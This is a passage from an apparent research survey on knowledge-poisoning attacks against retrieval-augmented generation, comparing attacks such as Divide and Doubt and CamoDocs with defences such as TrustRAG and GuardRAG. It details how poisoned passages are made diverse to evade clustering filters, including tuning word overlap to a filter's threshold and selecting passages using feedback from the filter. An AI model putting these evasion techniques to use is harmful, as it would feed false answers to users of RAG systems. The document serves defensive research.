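The gains are far too large to be sampling error. On HotpotQA they are 24 to 27 points with black-box access and 34 to 35 with white-box access. On Natural Questions they are 14 to 15 points with black-box access and 21 to 23 with white-box access. The attack did better than PoisonedRAG against both defences with every model, although the rates varied a lot. For example, black-box success against TrustRAG on HotpotQA was 39% with Llama, 28% with Qwen and 20% with Mistral.

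The results for SeCon-RAG add little independent evidence, because Chen and colleagues' versions of the two defences use the same clustering pre-filter. Under the rule Si and colleagues chose, a passage that passes the clustering test also passes the rest of SeCon-RAG's first stage.

Across all nine systems, black-box success on HotpotQA averaged 67.4%, compared with 53.4% for PoisonedRAG and 55.2% for Adversarial Decoding, the strongest of six other attacks in the comparison. Nearly all of the 14-point lead over PoisonedRAG came from four defences: TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG, Astute RAG, and RAGuard, which flags passages partly for being unusually similar to the question. On the other five systems, including the undefended one and RobustRAG, the lead averaged 0.6 points. On Natural Questions, the overall black-box lead was 6.5 points, and PoisonedRAG did better in 9 of the 27 combinations of model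 and system.

PoisonedRAG may also be too weak a baseline. Zhou and colleagues used a simple instruction to vary their poisoned passages, which succeeded against TrustRAG on 18% of HotpotQA questions with Mistral Nemo. Divide and Doubt's black-box rate was 20% with a smaller Mistral model. The experiments differ in several ways, including how they count successes, but Divide and Doubt's planning and checking may add less than the comparison with PoisonedRAG suggests. The gap was larger on Natural Questions, where the simple instruction achieved 8% and Divide and Doubt achieved 18% with the smaller model.

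### Distance between passages or shared wording

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the passages lying further apart in embedding space. As evidence, they used the Contriever retriever to measure the cosine similarity between passages for the same question. The HotpotQA figures appear below with the success rates against TrustRAG.

| Passages | Average similarity | Most similar pair | Success against TrustRAG |
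|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.90 | 0.94 | 2.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.70 | 0.77 | 2.3% |
| Divide and Doubt, black-box | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29.0% |
| Divide and Doubt, white-box | 0.66 | 0.72 | 36.3% |

Most of the black-box difference in average similarity, about 0.14, exists before the attacker adapts the passages for retrieval, so it comes from their content. The fall on Natural Questions is similar, from 0.85 to 0.63.

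The white-box PoisonedRAG row is a problem for this explanation. Those passages are as far apart in Contriever's space as the black-box Divide and Doubt passages, yet they hardly ever succeeded against TrustRAG, so distance alone isn't enough to get past the filter.

One reason may be that the filter uses a different embedding space. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG's filter with SimCSE, BERT and BGE, but not with Contriever. White-box PoisonedRAG optimises the opening words of its passages for Contriever, and the resulting garbled text might spread the passages apart in Contriever's space but have less effect in another model's. A similarity of 0.71 in Contriever can therefore be compared with TrustRAG's threshold only if the filter also uses Contriever. That threshold was 0.88 in Chen and colleagues' tests and 0.85 in the original paper.

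The other likely reason is shared wording, which TrustRAG's filter also checks. The false texts in white-box PoisonedRAG can still overlap, while Divide and Doubt caps the overlap between any two passages at 0.25, the same value as TrustRAG's published ROUGE-L threshold. Chen and colleagues say they set the cap without looking at how any defence responded, but because the values match, the passages should usually pass the wording test however close their embeddings are.

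Removing the limits on shared wording had a large effect. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen and averaged the results over both benchmarks and both kinds of access. "Defended success" is the average for TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG.

| Limit on shared wording | Undefended success | Defended success | Poisoned passages that survive the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and average | 93.0% | 43.6% | 90.5% |
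| Highest only | 93.0% | 43.8% | 90.3% |
| Average only | 93.2% | 40.9% | 81.0% |
| None | 94.8% | 26.5% | 42.9% |

The limits helped the passages survive the filter but did not make them more persuasive, since attack success without a defense stayed between 93% and 95%. A limit on the most similar pair was enough by itself.

Chen and colleagues also tried other measures of overlap. When they used SimCSE, an embedding model, to limit similarity, 84.9% of the poisoned passages survived and the attack success rate under the defence was 40.8%. Two simpler measures of shared words or characters gave survival rates of 65% and 74%. ROUGE-L did best, but the comparison favoured it because all the versions chose from drafts that the attacker had produced and revised using ROUGE-L. The SimCSE result suggests that keeping the passages' embeddings far apart can also protect them, if the attacker measures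 the distance with a suitable model.

Different roles appear to matter even without a limit on wording. With no limit, defended success was 26.5% in the ablation, whereas PoisonedRAG averaged about 3% in the corresponding main tests with Qwen. But these figures come from separate runs, and the full attack scored 43.6% in the ablation but 33.1% when averaged over the same model, benchmarks, defences and kinds of access in the main tests. Chen and colleagues generated new passages for the ablation, which may explain the difference. A gap of about ten points makes the 17-point effect of the limits less precise than it looks, although the fall in survival from 90.5% to 42.9% is harder to dismiss.

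An operator could respond by dropping the wording test, but only at the heavy cost in honest passages that Zhou and colleagues measured.

Most of TrustRAG's remaining protection came from its second stage, which checks the passages against the model's internal knowledge. About nine in ten poisoned passages survived the filter, yet fewer than half of the attacks succeeded, compared with 93% on the undefended system.

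### The passage that raises doubts

Chen and colleagues tested whether the doubting passage helps by replacing it with another supporting passage, leaving the budget unchanged. The success rates below are averages over both benchmarks, all three models, all nine systems and both kinds of access.

| Poison budget | Supporting passages only | One doubting passage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.5% | 52.8% |
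| 3 | 51.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The doubting passage added six to seven points at every budget. Two passages, one of them doubting, did about as well as three or four that only supported the answer. An attacker can therefore use less repetition with about the same success, which is a problem for filters that need several similar passages to detect an attack.

The doubting passage's benefit at a budget of five is harder to explain, because on HotpotQA the retrieved passages contain almost no honest evidence to cast doubt on. The opposing evidence may instead come from the model's memory, which TrustRAG and Astute RAG both use. A passage that questions the usual evidence could make that memory seem less reliable. This is a guess, because the averages do not show which defences the doubting passage affected most. The doubting passage may also make the poisoned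 set harder to group because its purpose is different.

In a separate test on HotpotQA, Chen and colleagues varied the budget from one to five poisoned passages, with five passages retrieved. Divide and Doubt had a higher average success rate than PoisonedRAG at every budget, and its average rose with each extra passage. Black-box PoisonedRAG did worse with two passages than with one, probably because a clustering filter can detect two similar passages.

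With a budget of one passage, Divide and Doubt uses a single supporting passage. It has no set to diversify and no doubting passage, so its lead at that budget must come from how it writes individual passages. This could also explain part of its lead at larger budgets, particularly against defences that do not compare passages with one another.

### When almost no honest passages remain

With five poisoned passages per question and five passages retrieved, Contriever returned 492 of the 500 Divide and Doubt passages (98.4%) on HotpotQA. That left only eight places for honest passages, so at least 92 of the 100 questions had none.

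This may explain the results for RAGDefender. On HotpotQA with black-box access, PoisonedRAG succeeded against this filter on 87% to 96% of questions and Divide and Doubt on 87% to 93%. The filter did far better in Kim and colleagues' tests, where the retrieved passages always included at least one unpoisoned passage.

Without that guarantee, RAGDefender cannot work as a filter, because it never removes every passage in a set. On HotpotQA, it counts only passages whose similarity to the others is above average, and all five cannot be above average. Its method for simpler questions divides the passages into two groups and removes only as many as one group contains. If all five are poisoned, the model therefore reads only false evidence, whether the passages are near-copies or very different. The HotpotQA results therefore don't show whether diversity defeats RAGDefender.

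The result on Natural Questions is harder to explain. Contriever returned only about 73% of the Divide and Doubt passages, leaving more than a quarter of the places for honest ones, yet RAGDefender reduced black-box success only from 88% to 83%. Contriever may have returned all five poisoned passages for many questions and very few for others, or the honest passages may not have contained the answer. In either case, removing some of the poisoned passages would leave the model with a false answer and little to contradict it.

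The same problem affects the TrustRAG results differently. When the set contains no honest passages, a low success rate for PoisonedRAG does not show that the filter could separate poisoned passages from honest ones. Chen and colleagues do not report a clean filtering rate, so their tests do not show what TrustRAG or SeCon-RAG would have discarded if the set had contained more honest passages.

The attack can succeed without filling every retrieved place. With a budget of two, at least three of the five retrieved passages came from outside the attacker's set for that question, and average success was still 52.8%. That average covers all nine systems, and Chen and colleagues give no separate figure for the clustering filters. Keeping the budget at five and retrieving ten or more passages would be a clearer test. GuardRAG, the filter that Jiao and colleagues published in October 2026, doubles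 the number of retrieved passages so that honest ones enter the pool, but its main results cover PoisonedRAG and an attack called POISONCRAFT, not Divide and Doubt.

### Other retrievers

The black-box passages do not depend on a particular retriever, so Chen and colleagues could test the same passages with two others, DPR and ANCE. They report averages over both benchmarks and separate figures for HotpotQA. The Natural Questions figures below are derived from those numbers. Each entry gives HotpotQA first, then Natural Questions.

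| Retriever | Poison retrieval recall | Undefended success | Success against TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98%, 73% | 88%, 83% | 30%, 17% |
| ANCE | 86%, 76% | 86%, 83% | 23%, 20% |
| DPR | 52%, 33% | 74%, 50% | 20%, 6% |

ANCE made little difference to attack success without a defense. With DPR, average recall fell to 42.6%, and success fell on both benchmarks. The poisoned passages had not changed, and TrustRAG normally groups passages with its own embedding model, so they should have been as dispersed in that model's embedding space as before. Success against TrustRAG probably fell because fewer of them were retrieved and because DPR returned different unpoisoned passages.

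Even so, DPR did not stop the attack. On HotpotQA it returned about half of the poisoned passages, and the undefended system still gave the target answer on 74% of questions. Because each passage supports the answer by itself, the attack can still work when two or three of the five are not retrieved. Chen and colleagues did not run PoisonedRAG with DPR or ANCE, so it is unclear whether changing the retriever weakens diverse passages more than similar ones.

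Embedding geometry is one reason to expect some loss. The bound derived for CamoDocs limits five passages' average cosine with the question to about 0.84 when their average similarity to one another is 0.63, as on Natural Questions, and to about 0.94 when it is 0.85, as for PoisonedRAG's passages. Contriever ranks by dot product in these tests, so a passage can partly make up for a lower cosine with a longer vector. The loss was small in practice. Black-box success on Natural Questions without a defense averaged 88% for Divide and Doubt and 90% for PoisonedRAG.

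## Cluster detection against diverse passages, and its cost to honest evidence (October 2026)

Divide and Doubt raised attack success against TrustRAG on HotpotQA from 2% to 29% by making poisoned passages less alike. A filter could be made to flag looser groups, but it would then remove more honest passages that happen to agree. GuardRAG, a filter that Jiao and colleagues published in October 2026, instead sets a separate similarity threshold for each question. It lacks TrustRAG's second stage, which consults the language model's own knowledge, so its results test clustering more directly.

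### How GuardRAG picks a group to remove

GuardRAG works after retrieval and before the language model reads anything:

1. The retriever returns twice the usual number of passages, which in the main tests means ten instead of five.
2. Where two passages have a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, the filter keeps only the higher-ranked one.
3. The BGE embedding model turns each remaining passage $j$ into a vector $h_j$ of length 1, and the filter finds the distance to the nearest other passage:
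$$\delta_j = \min_{t \neq j} \lVert h_j - h_t \rVert.$$
4. The filter sorts these distances and looks for the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap becomes the threshold $\tau$ for this question. If the midpoint is above 0.702, the filter sets $\tau$ to zero.
5. Agglomerative clustering, which RAGDefender also uses, merges the closest groups as long as the average distance between their members is within $\tau$.
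6. The filter scores every group of three or more passages and removes the one with the highest score. If no group is that large, it removes nothing.

Step 4 assumes that every poisoned passage has a close neighbour and that most honest ones do not. If so, the sorted distances should jump where the poisoned passages end. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on MS MARCO, with five poisoned passages among ten, the question-specific threshold removed 95% of the poisoned passages and 10% of the honest ones, while a fixed threshold of 0.6 removed 83% and 24%.

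The score of a group $C_i$ multiplies three quantities:

$$S_i = \cos(q, \mu_i) \cdot \log(|C_i| + 1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}.$$

Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $\mu_i$ is the centre of the group, $\sigma_i$ is the average distance of its members from that centre, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group scores highly if it is relevant to the question, large and tight. Tightness can easily outweigh size, because halving $\sigma_i$ roughly doubles the score, whereas doubling a group from three passages to six raises it by only 40%. The formula does not measure whether the passages are true.

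Two limits are meant to protect honest evidence. The minimum group size stops the filter from removing a pair of honest passages just because they are similar, and the cap on the threshold stops it from merging passages that are only loosely related. Jiao and colleagues set the cap at 80% of 0.877, the average distance they had measured between honest passages.

### One rule, two outcomes

Jiao and colleagues work through two questions in detail, each with five poisoned passages among the ten retrieved. One is the question about Macungie's county. The other asks what the IFFHS, a federation that compiles football statistics, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. The correct answer is the world's best goalkeeper, and the target answer is the world's best defender.

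| | Schmeichel | Macungie |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distances, poisoned | 0.319, 0.319, 0.324, 0.338, 0.362 | 0.348, 0.348, 0.361, 0.361, 0.413 |
| Nearest-neighbour distances, others | 0.611, 0.612, 0.735, 0.800, 0.951 | 0.311, 0.311, 0.533, 0.572, 0.822 |
| Largest gap | 0.362 to 0.611 | 0.572 to 0.822 |
| Threshold | 0.486 | 0.697 |
| Passages removed | 5 poisoned | 5 poisoned, 4 honest |

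In the Schmeichel case, the largest gap falls exactly between the poisoned passages and the rest. The five poisoned passages form one cluster and every other passage stays on its own. The model then reads a passage that gives the correct title, one that identifies Kasper's father, and three with background information, and it answers correctly.

The honest passages about Macungie are much closer together. Two of them describe the borough in nearly the same words, and at 0.311 they are the closest pair in the list, including the poisoned passages. The largest gap therefore comes after the honest passages, and the threshold is high enough to merge all nine passages about the town. The filter removes them and leaves only a page of apartment listings. The model still answers "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, so the question counts as correct in the accuracy figures even though no evidence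 for the answer remains.

The page of apartment listings caused this loss, because its distance from everything else created the largest gap. Without it, the largest gap would have been between 0.413 and 0.533, and the threshold would have been 0.473. The two borough descriptions would probably have formed a pair too small to remove, and the filter might have removed only the poisoned passages. This is uncertain because Jiao and colleagues print only the nearest-neighbour distances. Retrieving more passages brings in more honest evidence but also makes an irrelevant passage like this one more likely.

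The filter also nearly made the opposite error of passing all five poisoned passages to the model. If the apartment page had been about 0.01 further from its nearest neighbour, the midpoint would have exceeded the cap, and the filter would have set the threshold to zero, switching clustering off. A cap that lowered the threshold to 0.702 instead would avoid this sudden change, although in this case it would still have removed the honest passages.

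### Results against attacks that form clusters

The main tests used 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five poisoned passages per question and ten retrieved. The attacks were black-box and white-box PoisonedRAG, and POISONCRAFT, which builds its passages from a fixed template, common keywords and an optimised ending. Each entry below gives the attack success rate averaged over six language models, the share of poisoned passages removed, and the clean filtering rate, in that order.

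| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4%, 100%, 3% | 1%, 100%, 6% | 8%, 95%, 10% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 6%, 99%, 1% | 6%, 98%, 2% | 16%, 87%, 8% |
| POISONCRAFT | 2%, 99%, 0% | 5%, 98%, 0% | 3%, 99%, 1% |

GuardRAG did far better than the voting defences in the same setting. Against GPT-4o, for example, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 0% to 8% of questions with GuardRAG and 37% to 46% with ReliabilityRAG, depending on the benchmark. The comparison leaves out TrustRAG and RAGDefender, so it does not show whether GuardRAG improves on earlier clustering filters.

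Removing a cluster of retrieved passages accounts for most of the fall in attack success, while retrieving more passages mainly improves accuracy. With Llama-2-13B and three poisoned passages per HotpotQA question, attack success was 76% when the system retrieved five passages and had no defence. Clustering those five passages and removing one cluster cut attack success to 8%, but accuracy was only 60% because at most two honest passages remained. With the same defence and ten retrieved passages, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%.

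These results depend on the poisoned passages forming a single cluster. Jiao and colleagues found that they did so for 862 of the 900 attacked questions, and that the largest cluster contained, on average, 98.4% of the poisoned passages retrieved for a question. But none of the three attacks was designed to produce varied passages, and POISONCRAFT's shared template makes its passages especially easy to group. Of the 38 exceptions, 28 came from white-box PoisonedRAG, including 18 on MS MARCO. That attack's optimised openings spread the passages apart slightly as a side effect, which was enough to break up some clusters.

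The counting rule affects the size of GuardRAG's advantage. Jiao and colleagues use the looser rule, which accepts any mention of an answer, for both attack success and accuracy. For undefended Llama-2-13B on MS MARCO, attack success was 87% and accuracy was 23%. These total 110%, so at least 10% of the responses contained both the correct answer and the attacker's.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how misleading such a rule can be. They adapted TrustRAG to their own test system and put one poisoned passage among five retrieved for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The target answer appeared in 60 responses with the defence and in 60 without it, which suggests that TrustRAG had no effect. However, a language model judge classified 35 responses as endorsing the target without the defence and only 11 with it. Dahal and Xiong also read the 20 responses in which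 the target appeared only with the defence, and in 14 of them the model mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

This problem probably affects GuardRAG less than TrustRAG, because GuardRAG usually removes every passage that mentions the target. The low attack success rates against GuardRAG are therefore fairly reliable, but the rates for the undefended system and the voting defences may be too high.

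### Passages selected to look less alike

Jiao and colleagues tested two ways of breaking up the cluster. In one, they split the five poisoned passages into a group of three and a group of two, with different content in each group. In the other, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages and used GuardRAG's responses to select five that were less concentrated but still likely to be retrieved.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, GuardRAG | Poisoned passages removed | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
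|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of three and two | 76% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| Selected with feedback | 77% | 23% | 72% | 64% |

GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, so it could have removed little more than 60% of the split attack's passages if the group of three and the group of two had formed separate clusters. It removed 99%, so the five passages nearly always ended up in the same cluster, despite the attacker's changes to their content. The 6% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how an attacker would fare by separating the passages in the filter's embedding space.

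Selection with feedback nearly quadrupled attack success compared with the split attack, and accuracy was 24 points lower. On most questions, GuardRAG may have either caught the whole set of poisoned passages or missed it entirely. If it missed the set on 28% of questions and the attack succeeded on 77% of those, overall success would be about 22%, close to the reported 23%. Varying the passages did little to hurt their retrieval, since at least three poisoned passages still reached the top ten for 93% of questions.

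This attacker had the advantage of feedback from the filter, which neither CamoDocs nor Divide and Doubt uses. But the attacker could choose from only 15 passages, and Jiao and colleagues do not say that these differed in argument or role. Feedback might help more with a more varied pool, so 23% is not an upper limit on what an adaptive attack can do.

The limits that protect honest passages also protect some poisoned ones. GuardRAG's clustering cannot remove one or two poisoned passages unless honest passages join their group, so it is largely unable to remove InceptionRAG's pair or the passages used in single-passage attacks. Five poisoned passages would be equally hard to remove if they fell into groups of two, two and one. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter becomes unreliable when only a few poisoned passages are retrieved.

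The cap has a similar effect on widely spread sets. If five passages are more than 0.702 apart on average (a cosine similarity of about 0.75), they cannot form a single cluster by themselves, whatever the gap in the nearest-neighbour distances.

Greater dispersion can also make GuardRAG remove the wrong group. Suppose five poisoned passages lie an average of 0.45 from their centre, three honest ones lie an average of 0.25 from theirs, and both groups are equally relevant. The honest group scores nearly 40% higher despite being smaller, so GuardRAG would remove it and keep all five poisoned passages.

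### Would CamoDocs or Divide and Doubt get through?

The papers that introduced the three methods contain no direct evidence on this. Jiao and colleagues did not test GuardRAG against CamoDocs or Divide and Doubt. Neither Jung and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their attacks against GuardRAG, because it appeared later. Chen and colleagues list the absence of recent defences as a limitation.

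GuardRAG could have difficulty detecting Divide and Doubt, judging by how similar the attack's passages are to each other. On HotpotQA, the black-box passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, or a distance of about 0.76, which is above the cap. If the average distance were the same in GuardRAG's embedding space, the filter could not put all five passages in one cluster, though it might still find a group of three.

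However, Chen and colleagues measured that similarity with Contriever, while GuardRAG uses BGE, and the two can give very different values. White-box PoisonedRAG passages had an average similarity of 0.70 in Contriever's space. For the same kind of attack, Jiao and colleagues found an average distance of 0.49 in BGE's space, which implies a similarity of about 0.88, and GuardRAG removed 99% of those passages. The two studies did not use identical passages, but most of the spread in Contriever's space seems to disappear in BGE's. Divide and Doubt's passages should keep more of their spread in BGE's space, because most of it comes from what they discuss rather than from openings optimised for Contriever.

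CamoDocs passages are closer together, with an average similarity of 0.84 in TrustRAG's embedding space. That corresponds to a distance of about 0.57, which is within GuardRAG's cap, so GuardRAG could catch them if the largest gap fell in the right place. But half of each CamoDocs passage is harmless text on the question's subject, so honest passages might fall into the same cluster. Jung and colleagues also inject ten passages per question, enough to fill all of GuardRAG's retrieval slots and leave no honest evidence.

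### When honest passages repeat each other

GuardRAG also has a drawback when there is no attack. Jiao and colleagues ran it on ordinary retrieved passages, on sets with added near-identical copies of correct passages, and on sets with added paraphrases of honest passages.

| Passages, all honest | Accuracy | Clean filtering rate | Removed as near-duplicates, per question | Removed as a cluster, per question |
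|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With paraphrases | 72% | 35.6% | 0 | 3.56 |

Near-copies did no harm. The filter deleted more than two passages per question but always kept one version of each, so no information was lost. The clean filtering rate of 27.2% therefore overstates the damage. Paraphrases have a similarity below 0.98, so they survive duplicate removal and form a tight cluster. The filter removes the whole cluster, and accuracy falls by 18 points. Jiao and colleagues do not report accuracy on the paraphrased sets without GuardRAG, but extra correct passages alone would be unlikely to cause such a drop.

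The filter also removed 11.4% of honest passages from ordinary sets, compared with at most 10% in the main tests with poisoned passages. One reason is that GuardRAG removes at most one group per question. That group usually consists of poisoned passages during an attack, but it can only be honest when there is no attack. Each removed group has at least three passages, so an average of 0.80 removed passages per question means that the filter removed a group from at most 27% of ordinary questions.

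Honest agreement looks like coordination because the score measures features that both produce. Passages that answer the same narrow question are all relevant to it, and a well-documented fact has many such passages. Their embeddings are also close together, because there are few ways to say which county a town is in and authors often rely on the same source. The two nearly identical descriptions of Macungie, for example, may well have a common source. Five news sites that rewrite one press release can produce the same pattern of embeddings as one attacker who rewrites a false claim five times.

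Malicious coordination differs from legitimate agreement in who wrote the passages and whether the writers acted independently, and an embedding records neither. Jiao and colleagues describe separating the two as an open problem.

Results on HotpotQA understate the problem for simpler questions, because the honest passages for one HotpotQA question often cover different subjects, such as Kasper Schmeichel and his father. When the answer is a single fact, most of the useful passages repeat it. This may be why GuardRAG removed 10% of honest passages on MS MARCO in the black-box test but only 3% on HotpotQA.

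The cap may also be too high for the honest passages in attacked sets. Jiao and colleagues based it on an average distance of 0.877 between honest passages, but they report averages of only 0.65 to 0.68 in the attacked sets and do not explain the difference. Poisoned passages took half the places in those sets, so the honest ones were probably the best matches for the question and therefore closer to one another. Applying the same 80% rule to these lower averages would give a cap of about 0.54. That would have kept the four honest Macungie passages, but only by switching clustering off, which would also have kept the five poisoned ones.

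An attacker might exploit this weakness without writing anything false, by adding paraphrases of the honest evidence so that a clustering filter removes it. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) list getting honest documents blocked as one of the attacker's goals in their threat model. Jiao and colleagues' paraphrase test resembles this attack, although they designed it to represent ordinary repetition.

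### Questions that no model can answer from memory

Accuracy on familiar benchmarks can hide the loss of honest evidence, as the Macungie case shows. Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by using NeoQA, the benchmark of invented news events. Its developers release it encrypted to make its content less likely to enter training data. The test used Llama 3.1 8B to answer 1,157 questions, with five articles retrieved for each from a collection of 1,440. The table gives results without any attack.

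| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.3% | 37.2% |
| Accuracy with retrieval, no defence | 29.1% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy with retrieval and TrustRAG | 5.8% | 43.7% |
| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91.5% | 12.8% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the evidence. Accuracy fell almost to the level without retrieval, losing about 90% of the benefit of retrieval. On HotpotQA, nearly half of the benefit was lost, because retrieval had added 11.9 points and TrustRAG lowered accuracy by 5.4. An operator who looked only at HotpotQA accuracy would miss most of this loss.

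NeoQA is probably an unusually hard case for a clustering filter. Its articles cover only 12 fictional timelines, with an average of 120 articles each, so the best matches for a question are likely to describe the same events. A language model generated the events, and if it also wrote the articles, they would share a style. Zhou and colleagues explained the similarity of poisoned passages in much the same way. The 91.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what TrustRAG would remove from articles by many independent journalists. The result is more relevant to collections where many documents follow one template or describe the same incident, such as company reports or support tickets.

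Changing TrustRAG's similarity threshold did not solve the problem. Jung and colleagues tried ten values between 0.10 and 0.99, and accuracy without an attack never rose above 12.6%. Even at 0.99, the defence removed 64% of the passages. It is unlikely that so many articles were practically identical, so another part of TrustRAG, such as its test for shared wording, may have caused some of the loss.

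The same experiment shows what it costs to make a filter strict enough to catch varied passages:

| TrustRAG's threshold on NeoQA | CamoDocs success | Passages removed without an attack | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9.0% | 97.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.80 | 11.5% | 97.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 25.2% | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 25.0% | 63.9% | 12.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 cut the attack's success by almost two-thirds. But at 0.70 the system discarded 98% of its evidence even when there was no attack, so it barely used retrieval.

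At its default threshold of 0.88, TrustRAG removed 55% of passages during a CamoDocs attack, compared with 91.5% without one. The filter was apparently less likely to remove camouflaged passages than honest news articles. Accuracy was also slightly higher under attack, at 9.1%. Some honest articles may have survived because the mixed set was less uniform, or the harmless halves of the CamoDocs passages may have helped, since the attacker gives the correct answer to the model that writes them.

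Jiao and colleagues did not test GuardRAG on questions of this kind. GuardRAG removes at most one group of passages, so it should keep more evidence than TrustRAG when the honest passages cover several subjects. But if all ten retrieved articles described the same event, GuardRAG could group most of them together and remove them.

### How often filters remove honest passages

Kumar and Sahaym compared several defences on the same four collections, one from Natural Questions and three of medical, financial and legal text. They added PoisonedRAG-style passages and measured the share of honest passages that each defence wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate). This was 24.4% for TrustRAG's clustering stage, 5.7% for RAGDefender, and 42.0% for a check for contradictions between passages, based on ReliabilityRAG. Comparing passages by their claims instead of their embeddings therefore does not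 necessarily preserve more honest evidence.

GuardRAG's rates of 0% to 10% under attack and 11.4% on ordinary passages look reasonable beside these, but they come from different collections and retrieval depths. They also measure only how many passages the filter removed. Losing one of ten passages matters much more if it is the only one with the answer than if it is a page of apartment listings. A more useful measure would be the share of questions for which at least one honest passage containing the answer survives, which Jiao and colleagues do not report.

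Many papers report even less. Of the 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 give no false-positive rate at the setting the defence would actually use. GuardRAG was not among the 21.

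## Detectors that do not compare passages, and the choice of threshold (2024 to 2026)

Clustering filters depend on poisoned passages being similar to one another and honest ones being different from one another, and neither is guaranteed. Other detectors examine a passage's wording, its closeness to the question, or its influence on the model's answer, so they can in principle catch a poisoned passage that resembles no other. They also need a threshold for what counts as suspicious, and a threshold that works on one set of poisoned passages can fail on another.

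### Unusual wording and unusual closeness to the question

White-box PoisonedRAG passages begin with garbled words and continue in fluent prose, so the perplexity of the whole passage can look normal. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, therefore score the two halves of each passage separately. Their method, RAGuard, has four steps:

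1. The system retrieves more passages than it will use, to bring in more honest ones.
2. A language model gives each half of a passage a score $f$, the logarithm of its perplexity.
3. For a passage $R$ with halves $R_1$ and $R_2$, the filter computes
$$f(R_1) - f(R_2) \quad \text{and} \quad \max\big(f(R_1), f(R_2)\big),$$
as well as the passage's similarity to the question.
4. The filter removes the passage if the difference is unusually high or low, or if either of the other two values is unusually high. The highest-ranked passages that remain go to the answering model.

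The operator needs a language model that outputs probabilities, but does not need access to the model that answers questions. RAGuard takes a random sample of texts from the collection and sets each cut-off for unusual values so that the most extreme 2.5% of the sample at the relevant end lies beyond it. A text can be flagged because the difference is either too high or too low, so the tests together can flag up to 10% of ordinary texts.

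Applied as written, the similarity test would remove nearly every retrieved passage. In a collection of 2.7 million passages, about 67,000 are in the top 2.5% for similarity to a given question, and the retriever's top results will almost always be among them. Kumar and Sahaym avoided this problem in their version by setting the cut-offs from unpoisoned passages that the retriever had returned. Their version flagged 9.8% of unpoisoned passages on average.

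Cheng and colleagues also offer a theorem that guarantees a minimum accuracy, but the guarantee is very weak. If $x$ is the poisoned share that remains after filtering and the model reads $k$ passages, accuracy is at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)^2 x\,k\right).$$

With five passages, this never exceeds about 3%, and it falls to zero when no poison remains. The theorem also multiplies the miss rates of the three tests. This is valid only if passing one test doesn't make a passage more likely to pass another, but a fluent passage will tend to pass both perplexity tests.

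In Chen and colleagues' HotpotQA tests of RAGuard, black-box PoisonedRAG, the original attack, succeeded on only 4% to 8% of questions, but Divide and Doubt succeeded on 57% to 70%. Both attacks use fluent text, so the perplexity tests probably contribute little. The gap more likely arises because PoisonedRAG copies the question exactly, which makes its passages unusually close to it, while Divide and Doubt gives each passage its own version of the question.

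Attackers can also aim directly at fluency, as CamoDocs does when it chooses replacement words. Confundo, an attack from February 2026, optimises for fluency together with its other aims, so it is built to avoid the flaw that a perplexity filter detects.

### Counting words

FilterRAG, from August 2025, measures how much of a passage repeats the question and its answer. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first have a small language model answer the question from each passage alone. For a question $q$, a passage $d$ and the small model's answer $a$, they compute

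$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\sum_{w \in (q \oplus a) \cap d} \mathrm{freq}(w, d)}{\text{number of different words in } d}.$$

The sum counts how often the passage uses words that match the question or the answer, or are close to them in meaning. The filter removes any passage whose density reaches a threshold. A poisoned passage has to match the question and state the target answer, often in a few dozen words, so its density should be high. The small model supplies the answer, so the operator doesn't have to know the attacker's target answer. The method also needs no access to the answering model's internals.

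Adding harmless text to a poisoned passage weakens this signal. If matching words occur ten times in a passage with 25 different words, the density is 0.40. Adding harmless text with 25 new words and no matches lowers it to 0.20. CamoDocs and Micro-Collaborative Poisoning both mix false text with harmless text, whereas Edemacu and colleagues designed FilterRAG to defend against PoisonedRAG. A short, legitimate passage that answers the question directly would also have a high density.

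Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to choose. Their second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a classifier that also uses perplexity, the probability of the small model's answer, and the undivided word count. The classifier learns from labelled examples of poisoned passages, so it may miss attacks that differ from them.

### Attention and other signals inside the model

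RevPRAG, from November 2024, looks for signs of poisoning in the answering model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while answering. Edemacu and colleagues point out that such methods need access to the model's internals, which providers of proprietary models rarely give. RevPRAG's evaluation was unusually large, with 1,500 questions per dataset according to Kumar and Sahaym, and it reported false alarms.

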